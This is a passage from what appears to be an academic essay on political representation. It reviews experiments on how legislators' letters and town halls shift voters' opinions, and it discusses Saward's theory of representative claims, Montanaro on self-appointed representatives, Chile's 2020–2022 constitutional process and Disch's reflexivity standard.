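Minozzi and colleagues call the long-term effect surprisingly strong, but their evidence for that is thin. Three months after the meeting with Levin, the gain in approval had fallen from 11 points to 5, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 14. They did not measure positions on waterboarding again. Participants were also paid volunteers who had read the background material first. Abernathy, Esterling and colleagues (2019) found that telephone town halls with four members of Congress also improved constituents' opinions of the member, which supports the finding on trust but not the one on policy.

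Legislators can reach far more people by letter than in meetings. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) reports an experiment in which eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest agreed to randomize what they wrote to their constituents. The researchers chose the four positions of each legislator that were probably least popular in the district and interviewed voters about them. Constituents then received letters only about issues on which they disagreed with the legislator or had no opinion.

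In the first study, one legislator sent a letter to half of 1,146 voters and nothing to the rest. The researchers reached 395 of the 1,146 again a week after the letters arrived. Voters who had been sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue it discussed.

The second study involved seven legislators and 17 issues, including the minimum wage and marijuana. Voters received a letter with no political content, a letter that stated the legislator's position with almost no justification, or a letter that gave full arguments for the position. The letter with almost no justification moved opinion by about 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The letter with full arguments moved it by about 2 points, which could be chance, so there was no sign that arguments helped. Learning that their legislator disagreed with them lowered voters' opinion of the legislator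 by at most about 3 points, if at all.

The result does not fit easily into Mansbridge's distinction. A legislator who announces a position with hardly any reasons has neither educated anyone through arguments on the merits nor deceived them. Broockman and Butler suggest voters may reasonably assume their legislator knows more about the subject. In Study 2, however, only about 20% of the voters who received the non-political letter had heard of their legislator, so this trust can't have rested on much knowledge of the person.

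The letters also don't show that arguments never matter, because they arrived without any reply from an opponent and some people may not have read to the end. John Sides's Monkey Cage article cites a study by Jennifer Jerit of the debate over Clinton's health plan, which found that supporters of reform gained more by answering their opponents' arguments than by presenting the issue in their own terms.

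### What the studies measured

The table shows which of the four effects each study examined. Trust here includes general approval of a politician. The figures for the experiments are points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Study | Position on a policy | Which issues matter | Group people see themselves in | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | Seldom moved towards the president | Not measured | Not measured | Speeches had little effect on approval |
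| Canes-Wrone | Mostly favourable before the speech | Inferred from budgets | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lenz | Voters adopted their candidate's position | Little sign of change | Not measured | Seldom depended on earlier policy views |
| Minozzi and colleagues | Up to 14 points closer to the politician | Not measured | Not measured | Rose by 8 to 12 points |
| Broockman and Butler | 2 to 6 points closer to the legislator | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change in approval |

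The results for changes of position should ease the strongest fears of manipulation. Suppose the representative who raised support for a bill from 40% to 55% had instead sent everyone a letter that had the same effect as in Broockman and Butler's first study. About 6.5% of the 60% who did not support the bill would have come to support it, raising total support to about 44%. That might decide a close vote, but it wouldn't let a representative create a majority for any policy at will.

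The town halls had larger effects on far fewer people. The 19 House meetings together reached fewer than 400 constituents, while a single House member represents about 700,000 people. A politician has to choose between influencing many people slightly and a few people strongly, a limit that does not apply to a chatbot. Opponents can also hold meetings and send letters, and Edwards's results suggest that the two sides' efforts often cancel out.

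### Opinions and identities

The same evidence counts against a strong form of constructivism, which holds that representatives largely create people's wishes. Reagan had eight years, a national audience and a gift for speaking, and he still couldn't get most Americans to support the Contras. But few constructivists hold this view. Bourdieu thought that a completely artificial group would never catch on, and Laclau began with demands that people already had.

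The constructivists' main claim concerned how people come to see themselves as a group, and none of the studies in the table tested it. Broockman and Butler interviewed people a week after a letter arrived, whereas Solidarity took about a year to gather its ten million members, and other political identities probably take much longer to form. The survey would also record no effect if a voter read about the minimum wage and started to think of low-paid workers as "us" but kept the same opinion of the policy.

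This gap in the evidence does not support constructivists, because an untested claim may still be false. Edwards's long comparisons give some reason for caution, since they show that years of advocacy do not always change opinion much. But opinions about spending may be a poor guide to identities, because people can decide that the government now spends enough on defence without changing which groups they feel they belong to.

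Constructivists can draw a better argument from Lenz's findings. Voters follow some politicians and not others, and the Danish voters moved with their own parties, so existing attachments seem to determine whom people follow. If earlier politicians helped create those attachments, their influence would continue whenever a voter later adopted a party's position, even though no short experiment could trace it to them. The argument depends on politicians having played that part, but people also acquire party loyalties from their parents, their neighbours and their own experience of governments, and these studies cannot separate those influences from the work of politicians.

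To test the idea, researchers would have to ask people repeatedly over several years which groups they belong to and what they think those groups need. They would also need something that reached only some people. Speeches are poorly suited to this because they reach almost everyone, and rivals answer them within hours. Laws that give benefits or duties to only one group are better suited.

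## Saward's representative claim and the test of acceptance, from 2006

The experiments with letters and town halls measured what voters thought about policies. But politicians also describe the voters themselves. They call a district hard-working, patriotic or angry, and then present themselves as the right person to speak for it. The British political theorist Michael Saward based a theory on this, first in his 2006 article and then in a 2010 book, also called *The Representative Claim*. In Saward's view, people claim to represent others, with or without an election, and those others may accept, dispute or ignore the claim. He argues that an election does not settle whether someone represents a group.

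### The parts of a claim

Saward's schema has five parts. A maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object. The object relates to a referent, and the maker offers the claim to an audience.

The table applies these terms to a member of parliament (MP) who claims to embody the interests of a constituency, and to the Irish singer Bono, who campaigned for debt relief for poor countries. In 2004 Bono said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice. He admitted that they had not asked him to, but added, "It's cheeky but I hope they're glad I do."

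| Part of the claim | An MP | Bono |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The MP | Bono |
| Subject | The MP | Bono |
| Object | The constituency's interests, as the MP describes them | The needs of voiceless Africans, as Bono describes them |
| Referent | The people who live in the constituency | The people who live in the African countries he means |
| Audience | The constituency | Western politicians |

The maker and the subject are the same person in both cases, but they can differ. A party's press officers make claims about its leader, and a company could present an AI system as speaking for its users. In Saward's most unusual example, Karl Marx offered workers the working class itself (the subject) as the symbol of a revolutionary future (the object).

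Almeida (2018), in *Representação política*, reports an objection to this part of the schema from the political scientist Pieter de Wilde. Politicians sometimes name other people as representatives to discredit them. A candidate who says that a rival represents the banks is making a representative claim about the rival, but hopes it will turn voters against the rival. Anyone who counts claims therefore has to consider what each maker wanted to achieve.

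The object is a picture of some people, and the referent is the people themselves. Saward compares them to a Rembrandt self-portrait and Rembrandt himself. An MP can't look up what a constituency needs, because its residents need many things and any description of their needs selects only a few.

*Making representations*, a comment in the *Critical Exchange on Michael Saward's the representative claim* (Schaap and Thompson 2012), argues that Saward could drop the referent, the "thing itself" behind rival pictures of a group. It argues that he can explain political argument by saying that people offer these pictures, and that the referent adds only metaphysics. This may be right about political argument, but Saward later makes legitimacy depend on whether people accept a claim, so his theory needs the actual people as well as pictures of them.

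### What Pitkin left out

Pitkin distinguished acting for people from standing for them, as a symbol or likeness does. Pitkin treated those who make likenesses as suppliers of information, much as a viewer might learn from a landscape painting how many trees were in a field. Saward objects that this leaves out politicians who portray their constituents and choose what to include. He thinks the debate about delegates and trustees leaves them out too, because both sides assume that someone can know what constituents' interests are. He suggests reversing the principal–agent model, so that the representative sets out what the constituents should be like and they have to live up to it.

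How a representative portrays people affects what that representative does for them. An MP who speaks of "hard-working families" has already begun to decide whose problems to raise, since the phrase leaves out a pensioner who lives alone. *Making representations* adds that such phrases are hard to contradict because they describe people and praise them at the same time. Saward argues that nobody can act for a constituency without some picture of it, and that Pitkin's theory explains little about where that picture comes from. He does not think such pictures can replace votes and speeches in parliament.

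Politicians can also be wrong about the voters they portray. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, and his party lost. Saward concludes that much of the audience did not accept the claim. The loss is weak evidence for his conclusion, because a voter could have shared the concern and still preferred Labour on the economy.

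### Audiences that answer back

Suppose a woman looks after her disabled husband and thinks of this simply as part of being married. A campaigner then gives a speech to "Britain's forgotten carers". The campaigner is inviting her to see herself as a carer, to agree that carers need paid leave, and to accept that the campaigner speaks for them. Saward calls this audience-creation, because the people the campaigner addresses may not have thought of themselves as a group before.

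She can also answer back, which Saward calls reading-back. She might agree that she is a carer but say that carers need money rather than leave, or question whether a campaigner who has never looked after anyone understands what carers need. Saward thinks that no maker of a claim can rule out such replies, although politicians usually try to. The possibility of such replies is his main reason for denying that representatives simply create their supporters.

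The campaigner's success could also leave carers with less of a voice. If the ministry invites the campaigner to its meetings, officials may decide that they have heard from carers. Saward calls this silencing, and warns that it favours small elites with the best access to the media and to institutions. He sees some compensation, because people need an identity before anyone can silence them by claiming to represent it, and that identity can later give them a basis for dissent.

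Zieliński (2024), in *Claims of Contemporary Political Representation Theory*, finds this complacent. Speaking for people without their agreement can be a kind of symbolic violence, and a letter rejecting the claim does not undo that violence. Much depends on how quickly people can reply. If the ministry has already cut the carers' allowance on the campaigner's advice, the carers' protest may come too late to help them.

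Makers also have to work with what their audience already knows. Saward borrows the art term "ready-mades" for familiar lines such as "I am one of you" or "you can trust me because I'm honest". In a country where voters expect politicians to reward their own supporters, candidates will present themselves as good providers, even if they hope to change the system. *Making representations* illustrates these limits with the example of votes for women. In one society, the idea might be inconceivable. In another, people could state it but almost everyone would find it absurd, because they assume that husbands and fathers speak for women. In a third, existing ideas about equality make it plausible. A campaigner could hope to succeed only in the third, although failed attempts in the second may help to make the idea plausible there.

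Saward also suggests that makers state their claims openly when the claims are new or controversial, and leave them implicit when the kind of claim is familiar. MPs rarely need to announce that they represent their constituencies, because electoral law and custom already establish it. Bono had no such backing, so he had to state his claim.

### The test of acceptance

The 2006 article set aside the question of which claims deserve support, and the 2010 book took it up. Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, restates the book's answer that a representative claim is democratically legitimate to the extent that the appropriate constituency accepts it, and continues to accept it, under suitable conditions.

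Acceptance means how people actually respond, not how a theorist thinks they should. Louis (2012), reviewing the book in *La représentation, condition de la démocratie ?*, notes that it can take many forms, from support in opinion polls to votes in an election. According to Almeida, Saward also counts tacit acceptance, when people do not object. No claim is inherently more democratic than another, which Louis teasingly takes to make Bono the equal of David Cameron, then prime minister. In Saward's theory the two do start as equals, but that can change once people respond.

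The appropriate constituency includes two overlapping groups. The intended constituency is the people the maker claims to speak for, and the actual constituency is the people who take the claim to be about them and made on their behalf. A farmer in Malawi who has never heard of Bono belongs to Bono's intended constituency but not to his actual one.

Audiences can likewise be intended or actual. Bono's intended audience was the leaders of rich countries, but his actual audience also included television viewers in Dublin. Applause from either group would add to his democratic legitimacy only if the people applauding were also among those he claimed to represent.

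The conditions concern how freely people can judge a claim. People must accept it intentionally and voluntarily, without threats of violence. Saward also wants a society with many places to make and dispute claims, fair access to the means of making them, different kinds of claimant, and claimants who respond to challenges. An observer should check whether some groups are so marginal that nobody hears them. All of these conditions are matters of degree. An observer can learn much more about a claim from low acceptance in an open society than from high acceptance in a closed one.

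Winning an election is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to represent people. Saward cites Sarah Maddison's research on a series of national bodies elected by Aboriginal people in Australia. They failed partly because the government had created and funded them and they had weak links to Aboriginal communities and organizations.

Where people cannot judge freely, Saward proposes a second-best rule of favouring claimants who are trying to bring about open conditions. One of his examples is Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the movement against military rule in Myanmar. Her later career shows that someone can work for a freer society without being ready to speak for everyone in it. In 2019, as the country's civilian leader, she defended Myanmar in an international court against the charge that it had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a minority to whom it denied citizenship.

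### A circle, and ways out of it

The test relies on people's judgment of a claim that may have helped to form that judgment. Take the politician who announces that small ecological farmers share an interest in a new law:

1. The politician describes scattered farmers as a group with a common interest, and offers to speak for it.
2. Some of the farmers begin to see themselves as members of this group.
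3. These farmers now take the politician to be speaking for them, so they form the actual constituency.
4. They accept the claim, partly because they have adopted the politician's description of them.
5. The test counts their acceptance as evidence that the claim is legitimate.

This resembles the case of the representative who campaigned for a bill until 55% of the district wanted it, but here the politician has also influenced who judges.

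Saward's definition of the constituency prevents the simplest form of circularity. Farmers who were unmoved by the claim are still part of the intended constituency, so their rejection counts. But the person making the claim decides whom it describes. If the politician speaks for "farmers who truly love the land", anyone who objects can seem to have left the group by objecting. Populist leaders who speak for "the real people" do the same.

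Open contestation offers a better solution. The claim has two parts, one about the farmers and one about the politician, and farmers can accept the first while rejecting the second. Once they think of themselves as ecological farmers, they can ask whether a rival would serve ecological farmers better. The group can then dismiss the politician who created it, as the teachers of 1968 dismissed Monsieur Bayet.

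Acceptance is also easier to judge after some time, because the law will have effects that representatives can't control with speeches. If it was supposed to raise the price of organic milk, farmers will see from their milk cheques whether it did. Acceptance after two or three years of such experience is better evidence than applause on the day of the announcement.

Both replies depend on the conditions of judgment. Farmers can compare rivals only if the rivals can reach them, and someone has to decide whether they can. In *Making Representations*, a later conference paper, Saward gives this task to theorists and other observers but leaves the verdict on the claim to citizens. That division makes sense, but it allows standards that do not come from the constituency. An observer who says that one party's control of the newspapers makes acceptance worthless is applying a view about what fair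 judgment requires. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati has raised related objections about claims outside elections, which rest only on civil rights such as free speech.

### Accepting and thinking it over

Almeida, a Brazilian political scientist, argues that constructivists have explained the freedom of representatives much better than the freedom of the people they represent. Pitkin had required both, but Almeida thinks Saward reduces the people's freedom to accepting or rejecting a claim.

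Almeida draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who thought that nobody forms preferences without outside influence. For Dworkin, people are autonomous when they can reflect critically on their preferences, and then keep or change them in light of values they hold more deeply. A farmer who got the idea of being an "ecological farmer" from a politician can still be autonomous if she can step back and ask whether she wants to be one.

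Two farmers might therefore both accept the politician, one without having heard anyone else and the other after listening to the main farmers' union and considering whether she would rather campaign as a small business owner. A survey would record the same answer from both. Saward's conditions make the second kind of acceptance more likely, but they describe the farmers' surroundings rather than their thinking.

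Almeida accepts that pluralism and contestation matter, but warns that they can make it harder for people to object. If forty organizations claim to speak for ecological farmers, for example, a farmer might never hear of most of the claims, let alone answer them. She also asks whether the test allows preferences to change through an exchange between representatives and the people they represent, since people can accept or reject a claim without influencing its content.

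Another difficulty is that the test leaves out people outside the represented group. Almeida stresses that politics has to reconcile the autonomy of individuals with that of the wider community. If the new law pays ecological farmers by raising the price of bread, the farmers' wholehearted acceptance makes the politician their representative, but it gives poorer families no reason to accept the law. Saward would probably agree, because he separates democratic legitimacy from social justice and from whether a decision is right, a limit on the test that its critics sometimes miss.

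### Montanaro on people who appoint themselves

After protests disrupted the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, *The Economist* asked rhetorically who had elected Oxfam. In the 2018 book *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Montanaro treats this as a real question about charities, campaigners and celebrities who "self-appoint" as representatives. The book develops a 2012 article in which, by Fossen's summary, the standard for such representatives was whether they empower their constituencies.

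Montanaro argues that self-appointed people are representatives if the relevant decision-makers treat them as such, whether or not they deserve it. For example, the World Bank consulted Oxfam about debt relief as a voice of the world's poor, and leaders of the G8 group of rich countries met Bono. Unlike Saward, Montanaro holds that the audience's recognition is enough to make someone a representative, though not a democratic one.

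To judge whether the representation is democratic, Montanaro compares the people the representative claims to speak for (the claimed constituency) with the people who can approve the representative's actions and demand an account of them (the authorizing constituency). Bono's claimed constituency was Africans suffering from poverty and disease. His authorizing constituency was the members of ONE, the organization he co-founded, which had more than seven million in 2016. If few of those members were among the Africans he spoke for, he answered mostly to people he did not claim to represent, and the charge of paternalism has some force.

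Montanaro then looks at results. The G8 promised to double its funding for African countries to fight poverty and disease, and Bono may have contributed to that promise. The result could have been very good for the people he spoke for without being democratic, because they had no way to stop him. She also asks how self-appointed representatives affect people outside the claimed constituency, and whether they speak for groups that already have plenty of influence.

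Montanaro argues for calling Bono a representative because this gives him duties to the people he talks about. If he were an advocate who represented nobody, he would owe an account only to his members and donors. *Making representations* suggests that Bono should ask whether Africans could speak for themselves, help them to do so if they cannot yet, and otherwise find out whether they are glad that he speaks for them and like how he portrays them.

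Montanaro's comparison is easier to apply than Saward's test, because an investigator can examine who belongs to an organization, who pays for it and who can remove its leaders. It does not remove the circle, since the representative still chooses how to describe the claimed constituency. In a separate paper, *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, Montanaro argues that the circle has a democratic use. A people cannot decide democratically who it is, because it would have to exist already to vote. Claims made on its behalf give it something to accept or reject, and so a chance to determine itself. This works only if people can reject the claims, which is why her concern with authorization matters so much.

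### Chile's Constitutional Convention

Between 2020 and 2022, Chileans had several chances to accept or reject people who claimed to speak for them. Mass protests and riots broke out in October 2019, and the next month the main parties agreed to hold a referendum on replacing the 1980 constitution from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. On 25 October 2020, 78% of voters chose to have a new constitution, and 79% wanted a specially elected convention, without sitting members of Congress, to write it. In May 2021 voters elected the convention's 155 members. Women and men had equal representation, indigenous peoples had 17 reserved seats, and nearly two-thirds of members were not professional politicians. On 4 September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the convention's draft.

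Álvarez Fuentes and Coleman (2024), in *Performing What Is Absent*, studied how the members had presented themselves. Once the Convention had settled its rules, each member could give an opening speech of up to five minutes. The researchers sorted the members into 22 groups according to how they later voted, and analysed four speeches from each group, 88 in all. They found four kinds of appeal, which many speakers combined:

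- Some divided the country into "us" and "them" and spoke for "us".
- Some presented the Convention as the historic moment when a long-excluded group came of age.
- Some offered their own lives as evidence, for example as the child of a worker and a single mother.
- Some spoke as trustees, and explained why they were qualified to look after other people's interests.

These open declarations fit Saward's suggestion that newcomers have to spell out their claims, but the study could not test it without a comparison group of ordinary members of Congress. The study also examined the speeches rather than how Chileans received them.

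The votes give some idea of how Chileans received these claims, but each vote was on something different. In 2020 Chileans approved a way of writing a constitution, before the Convention had any members whose claims they could accept. In 2021 they elected particular people, which comes closest to accepting their claims. In 2022 they voted on a text. A Mapuche voter could have felt that a Mapuche member spoke for her and still have disliked what the Convention wrote about the health system.

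Saward asks for continuing acceptance, which suggests giving more weight to the latest vote. The higher turnout in 2022 is another reason to do so. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and 2021 but compulsory in 2022. About 6.5 million people voted in the 2021 election for the Convention, and about 7.9 million later voted against its draft. Well over a million of those who rejected the draft had therefore taken no part in choosing the people who wrote it. Treating their silence in 2021 as tacit acceptance would have been a serious risk, which is a good reason to distrust that part of Saward's test.

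The national result in September 2022 left members who claimed to speak for the whole people of Chile with a poor case, but it did not settle the claims of those who said they spoke for one indigenous people. Nearly three-quarters of voters in La Araucanía, the heart of Mapuche territory, rejected the draft, but most people there are not Mapuche, so the figure does not show what Mapuche voters thought. Only separate evidence from an indigenous people could show whether it accepted its representatives.

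The rejection does support Saward's answer to the circularity problem. The Convention's members had described a people ready for a new beginning, and many had won seats with that description, but the people they described rejected their draft. The result also did not show that voters had accepted the Convention's opponents as their representatives. In December 2023 Chileans rejected a second draft, from a council dominated by the right, by about 56% to 44%.

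### Measuring claims and their reception

Wolkenstein and Wratil (2025), in *Political Representation as Communicative Practice*, propose a way to include citizens' responses in large quantitative studies. They define representation as a relationship that arises when citizens positively evaluate what politicians communicate in their official roles. Someone who votes for a party out of habit, expecting nothing from it, therefore has no representative relationship with its candidates. The definition also excludes Bono, who holds no office, so it covers much less than Saward's theory.

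Wolkenstein and Wratil begin by questioning the view that representation in Western democracies is in crisis, for which they cite Jacobs and Shapiro's book among others. In European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2020, trust in politicians rose in some countries, including Estonia and Switzerland, stayed much the same in France and Britain, and fell in a few, including Spain. Surveys from 1996 to 2016 on whether elected politicians try to keep their promises show no common trend either. Wolkenstein and Wratil infer that researchers who look only at policy may miss other things that citizens value, such as good explanations of decisions. They propose six dimensions to study, and apply some of them to how British MPs represented women voters in the 2019 election campaign.

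The trust figures do not refute Jacobs and Shapiro, who wrote about whether policy followed opinion in the United States. If crafted talk works, citizens may keep trusting politicians who ignore what they want. Trust surveys also do not meet Saward's test, because they do not measure whether people accept a particular claim about themselves.

Earlier studies tried to follow individual claims. Guasti and Geissel (2019), in *Saward's Concept of the Representative Claim Revisited*, reworked the concept for empirical use. In the same journal issue, Viola Joschko and Luis Glaser proposed a method for counting claims and measuring whether people validate them. Petra Guasti and Debora Rezende de Almeida compared Germany and Brazil by looking at claims of misrepresentation, in which someone says existing representatives do not speak for a group. Researchers can find such protests in newspapers and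 speeches far more easily than quiet acceptance, which often looks like indifference.

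## Disch's mobilization conception and reflexivity standard, from 2011

In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), the American political theorist Lisa Disch proposes judging a whole system of representation by its reflexivity, or openness to objections, whereas Saward's test is based on acceptance.

### The dilemma of democratic competence

Early opinion surveys found that most people knew little about politics. Many of the political scientists who ran them concluded that democratic representation was a fraud, because voters had no real opinions to represent. *Reprezentace je narativ, nikoliv fakt* (Disch, Broučková and Bíba, 2025), a November 2024 interview with Disch, discusses how later research changed this picture. Most people could not write an expert essay on pensions, but they can still cast an informed vote by following a party or public figure they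 respect. A nurse who has never read a pensions bill may vote much as she would have after reading it, because she knows her union opposes it.

This makes voters look more competent but less independent. In a passage Schulte quotes, Disch takes the research to show that people's ability to form preferences "depends on the self-interested communications of elites". The messages that help voters choose can also mislead them. Disch calls the resulting conflict the dilemma of democratic competence. Researchers find that preferences depend on context and on what politicians say, but still hold what Disch calls the "bedrock norm", that representation should start from preferences citizens already have. They also expect to be able to distinguish education from manipulation, which Disch thinks Mansbridge failed to do.

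Disch blames the norm rather than concluding that voters are unfit for democracy. People copy their opinions from others in most parts of life, and Disch sees no reason to treat this as cheating in politics. It also makes little sense to blame people for the choices they face. In a city with poor public transport, most people drive, which is better evidence about the transport than about their characters.

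Disch needs to claim that voters who relied on nobody would often choose worse. Showing that voters fall short of the norm isn't enough, since impartiality is a good standard for judges even though no judge is perfectly impartial. The stronger claim is plausible for people with little time for politics, like the nurse, but less plausible for those who follow a leader into a position they would reject if they heard the case against it.

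### One message or several

Framing experiments show that people's preferences can change with how a choice is presented, which makes it hard for a representative to take instructions from them. In an example by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain programme, but only 22% chose it when it was described as certain to let 400 people die.

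The political scientist James Druckman, whom Disch consulted and credits as a strong influence, tested in a 2004 experiment whether the effect would persist when people encountered competing versions. Some participants read only one version of this problem and of similar problems. Others also read the opposite version or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Exposure to both versions greatly reduced the effect and often removed it. This supports Disch's decision to look at the system rather than the voter, because the same kinds of people gave steadier answers once they had heard more than one side.

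In 2007 Dennis Chong and Druckman ran an experiment closer to a real campaign, giving people arguments both for and against a plan to limit a city's growth. Strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out, and repeating a weak argument achieved little. Competition changed the influence of framing but did not end it. An argument counted as strong if people found it persuasive, so a frightening falsehood could qualify. When Chong and Druckman later spread the messages over several weeks, people tended to follow the most recent one. Competition therefore protects people best when rival messages arrive close together and both sides can make a persuasive case.

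Disch's approach also changes the objection to crafted talk. Jacobs and Shapiro objected that politicians used polls to sell policies they had already chosen. If voters always form their preferences with the help of politicians who want to win, careful wording cannot be the only problem. In the fight over Clinton's health plan, a follower of Disch would worry more that supporters of single-payer insurance had so little chance to present their alternative to the public.

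### Mobilization and the constituency paradox

In *Realism for Democrats*, Disch (2018) uses "mobilization" to mean the creation of political groups, a step before what campaign managers mean by the word, which is getting their supporters to vote. Mobilization in Disch's sense "does not work on groups but solicits them into being". Disch builds on the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1960 that the outcome of politics depends on which of many possible conflicts becomes the main one. For example, a campaign about rents puts a tenant who drives on the same side as a tenant who takes the bus, while a campaign about parking sets them against each other.

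Disch gave Democracy Paradox the example of unleaded petrol. Americans in the 1970s did not start out worried about the lead in their fuel, but others worried about it for them and got them to pay more for petrol without it. Even Occupy Wall Street, which called itself leaderless, told people which side they were on with the slogan "We are the 99%".

Mobilization can serve any cause. *Realism for Democrats* cites a 1974 article on how the Nazi party won German farmers' votes by appearing to pursue their interests with more determination than other parties. The example shows why Disch needs a standard for judging mobilization. It also counts against the boldest version of the theory, because the farmers seem to have had some idea of their interests before the Nazis appealed to them.

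The constituency paradox is that representatives must appeal to constituencies and interests that only representation creates. A campaigner who addresses "Britain's forgotten carers" must speak as if they were already waiting for a spokesperson, although many of them will start to think of themselves as carers only because of the speech. For Disch, the paradox reflects two reasonable demands. Voters want to control their representatives, but a government that gave them exactly what they already wanted would never change anything.

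Disch argues that Pitkin had already recognized much of this. Pitkin began with cases in which one person acts for another, such as a man who is bad with figures, but warned against applying them directly to politics. A constituency is an unorganized crowd with conflicting interests, so a legislator has no single principal to obey. Pitkin therefore called political representation "primarily a public, institutionalized arrangement involving many people and groups", and wrote that representatives continually re-create the unity of the nation. Disch calls this idea "quasi-performative" because representatives help create the constituencies whose interests they claim to serve.

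In Disch's reading, Pitkin then retreated by insisting that the "re" in "representation" means the represented come first. Disch suggests it could mean repetition instead. On that view, representatives present a group over and over, and the group takes shape as they do.

This reading of Pitkin is only partly convincing. When a parliament works out a compromise between farmers and shoppers over food prices, it creates a policy that neither side wanted at the start. But both sides already had claims, and Pitkin's remarks about reconciling claims do not imply that representatives created those claims. The prefix can't settle the matter, because the history of a word is not evidence of how politics works.

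### What reflexivity requires

If representatives help to create constituencies, faithfulness to a constituency cannot be the test of good representation. Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, describes this as a deadlock and notes that one group of theorists responds by asking how many opportunities a system gives civil society to challenge it. Disch takes this approach. By her standard, representation is more democratic the more it does to mobilize objections, express and implicit, from the people it represents. It also needs "regular, structured ways of taking objections into account", in Disch's words as quoted by Schulte.

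An express objection could be a petition, a protest or a hostile question at a public meeting. People can also object implicitly, for example by leaving a party or staying home on election day. Including implicit objections matters because people with little education or free time often have no other way to object. It also makes the standard harder to apply, since someone has to interpret why they acted as they did.

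All of the represented must be able to object. Disch keeps Pitkin's condition that they be capable of judgment and action, and adds that they need the means to communicate and to act. Different sources of political messages must also compete, so that no single group dominates. Mobilizing people takes more than permitting them to organize. Disch told Democracy Paradox that people seldom organize themselves in large numbers, and that the wealthy are the most likely to do so when they feel their property is under threat. A country that allows protest but leaves its poorest tenants without organization would therefore do badly by this standard.

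Taking up an objection does not mean giving in to it. A legislature must at least respond formally and record the challenge. Schulte lists three principles that Disch draws from a constitutional design:

- Institutions should interlock, so that one has to review what another decides.
- They should widen a conflict, so that more people take part in judging it.
- Nobody's statement of what the people want should be beyond challenge, and everyone should have an equal right to ask for reconsideration.

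Disch cites the Marquis de Condorcet's draft constitution for France, which shows how this could work. The revolutionary Convention received the draft in 1793 but never adopted it. Under the draft, a citizen with fifty signatures could require a local assembly to debate a change in the law. If the assembly agreed, the proposal went to more and more assemblies and eventually to the national legislature, which had to consider it.

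Disch applies the standard to systems because one speaker's effect depends on what others say. The one-sided leaflet about the bypass does little harm in a town where opponents reply the next day, but even an honest letter can leave people badly informed if it is the only thing they read. When Gentile Fusillo (2022), in *Seeing Like a Representative*, asked Disch how people should judge a representative, Disch instead asked which constituencies the system mobilizes and which it marginalizes.

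This approach can also detect a problem missed by studies of responsiveness, which can show that a government follows the wishes of the rich more closely than those of other people. Disch argues that the deeper fault in American politics arises earlier, because the system helps wealthy people form and express their interests and makes it harder for those who want less inequality to mobilize. A poll of existing preferences would not record the demands of a group that never had the chance to form.

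### Two countries that close their railways

Suppose the governments of two countries, Norland and Sudland, want to close rural railway lines. They campaign equally well, and both parliaments then close the lines with the support of 55% of voters.

| | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Support for closure before and after the campaign | 40%, then 55% | 40%, then 55% |
| Signatures a new party needs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
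| Parties in television debates | Every party on the ballot | The two largest, which both favour closure |
| Petitions to parliament | A committee must publish a reply | Nobody has to reply |

Passengers in Norland start a party for people without cars. In the debates, the party argues that closure will cut villages off from their hospitals. The committee replies with a plan for buses, but the passengers still lose. Passengers in Sudland have the same worry but mostly share it with one another on station platforms.

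Congruence and the effect of the campaign are the same in both countries, but Norland is clearly more democratic by Disch's standard. Its 55% had heard the case against closure, while nobody knows how many people in Sudland would have changed their minds if they had heard it. The losers in Norland have also found allies, and can try again if the buses never come. Sudland has two competing parties, but their competition doesn't help here because they agree about the closure.

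The ranking is easy because Norland does better in every row where the two countries differ. If Norland had the open debates and Sudland had the committee that replies to petitions, the standard would not determine which country was more democratic, because Disch does not say how to weigh its parts against each other.

Disch supports reforms that would make the United States more like Norland. Disch and colleagues discuss ranked voting and "fusion", in which two parties nominate the same candidate and voters choose which party's line to use. Fusion was common in the nineteenth century, when it helped the antislavery movement build support. Fusion suits Disch's standard well because people can vote for a large party's candidate while registering an objection to that party.

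### Shaped objections and silence

The passengers' party in Norland is a representative too. Its leaders chose to speak for "people without cars" rather than for pensioners or villagers, so they helped create the objection that counts in Norland's favour under the standard. A bus company might even have paid for a rival campaign. Disch can accept most of this, because reflexivity does not require objections to come from people whom nobody has influenced, and an objection from any source can force a government to explain itself. But those with the most money can produce the most objections, and the standard gives no clear way to discount them.

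Disch relies on competition to limit this danger. In the 2024 interview, Disch argues that people overestimate the power of those who make disinformation, since rivals contradict them and listeners interpret messages in their own ways. When Bíba asked about the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, Disch answered that people believe it because they identify with Trump, not because anyone has given them evidence. Some of Disch's colleagues therefore think it is pointless to hope that rival statements will correct one another, and Disch admitted to having no clear view on this. This is a serious gap, because many people still believed the claim even though judges, election officials and newspapers had all publicly rejected it.

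Silence is as hard to interpret in Disch's theory as in Bourdieu's. Disch tends to take it as a sign that people have given up, and follows Schattschneider in treating low turnout as evidence of bias in the political system. *Realism for Democrats* discusses more than four million Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and did not vote in 2016. Most earned less than $50,000 a year, and their views on race, class and the environment were close to those of the Democratic Party. Only 43% reported that a candidate had contacted them.

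The survey of their opinions makes it unlikely that these people had no political preferences. The contact figure is weaker evidence, because campaigns prefer to approach people who seem likely to vote. Disch gives no general rule for interpreting silence without such a survey. Removing a barrier would be a partial test. If Sudland lowered its requirement to 1,000 signatures and still no passengers' party appeared, it would be more reasonable to think that passengers did not mind the closures much.

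### What one representative owes

Schulte objects that the standard gives individual representatives almost no duties. The people who design a constitution are responsible for interlocking institutions, and a politician may widen a conflict merely to win votes. The one exception is the requirement to take objections into account, which Disch says holds "for a system as for an individual". Schulte thinks this sounds much like Pitkin's responsiveness, which Disch had set out to replace.

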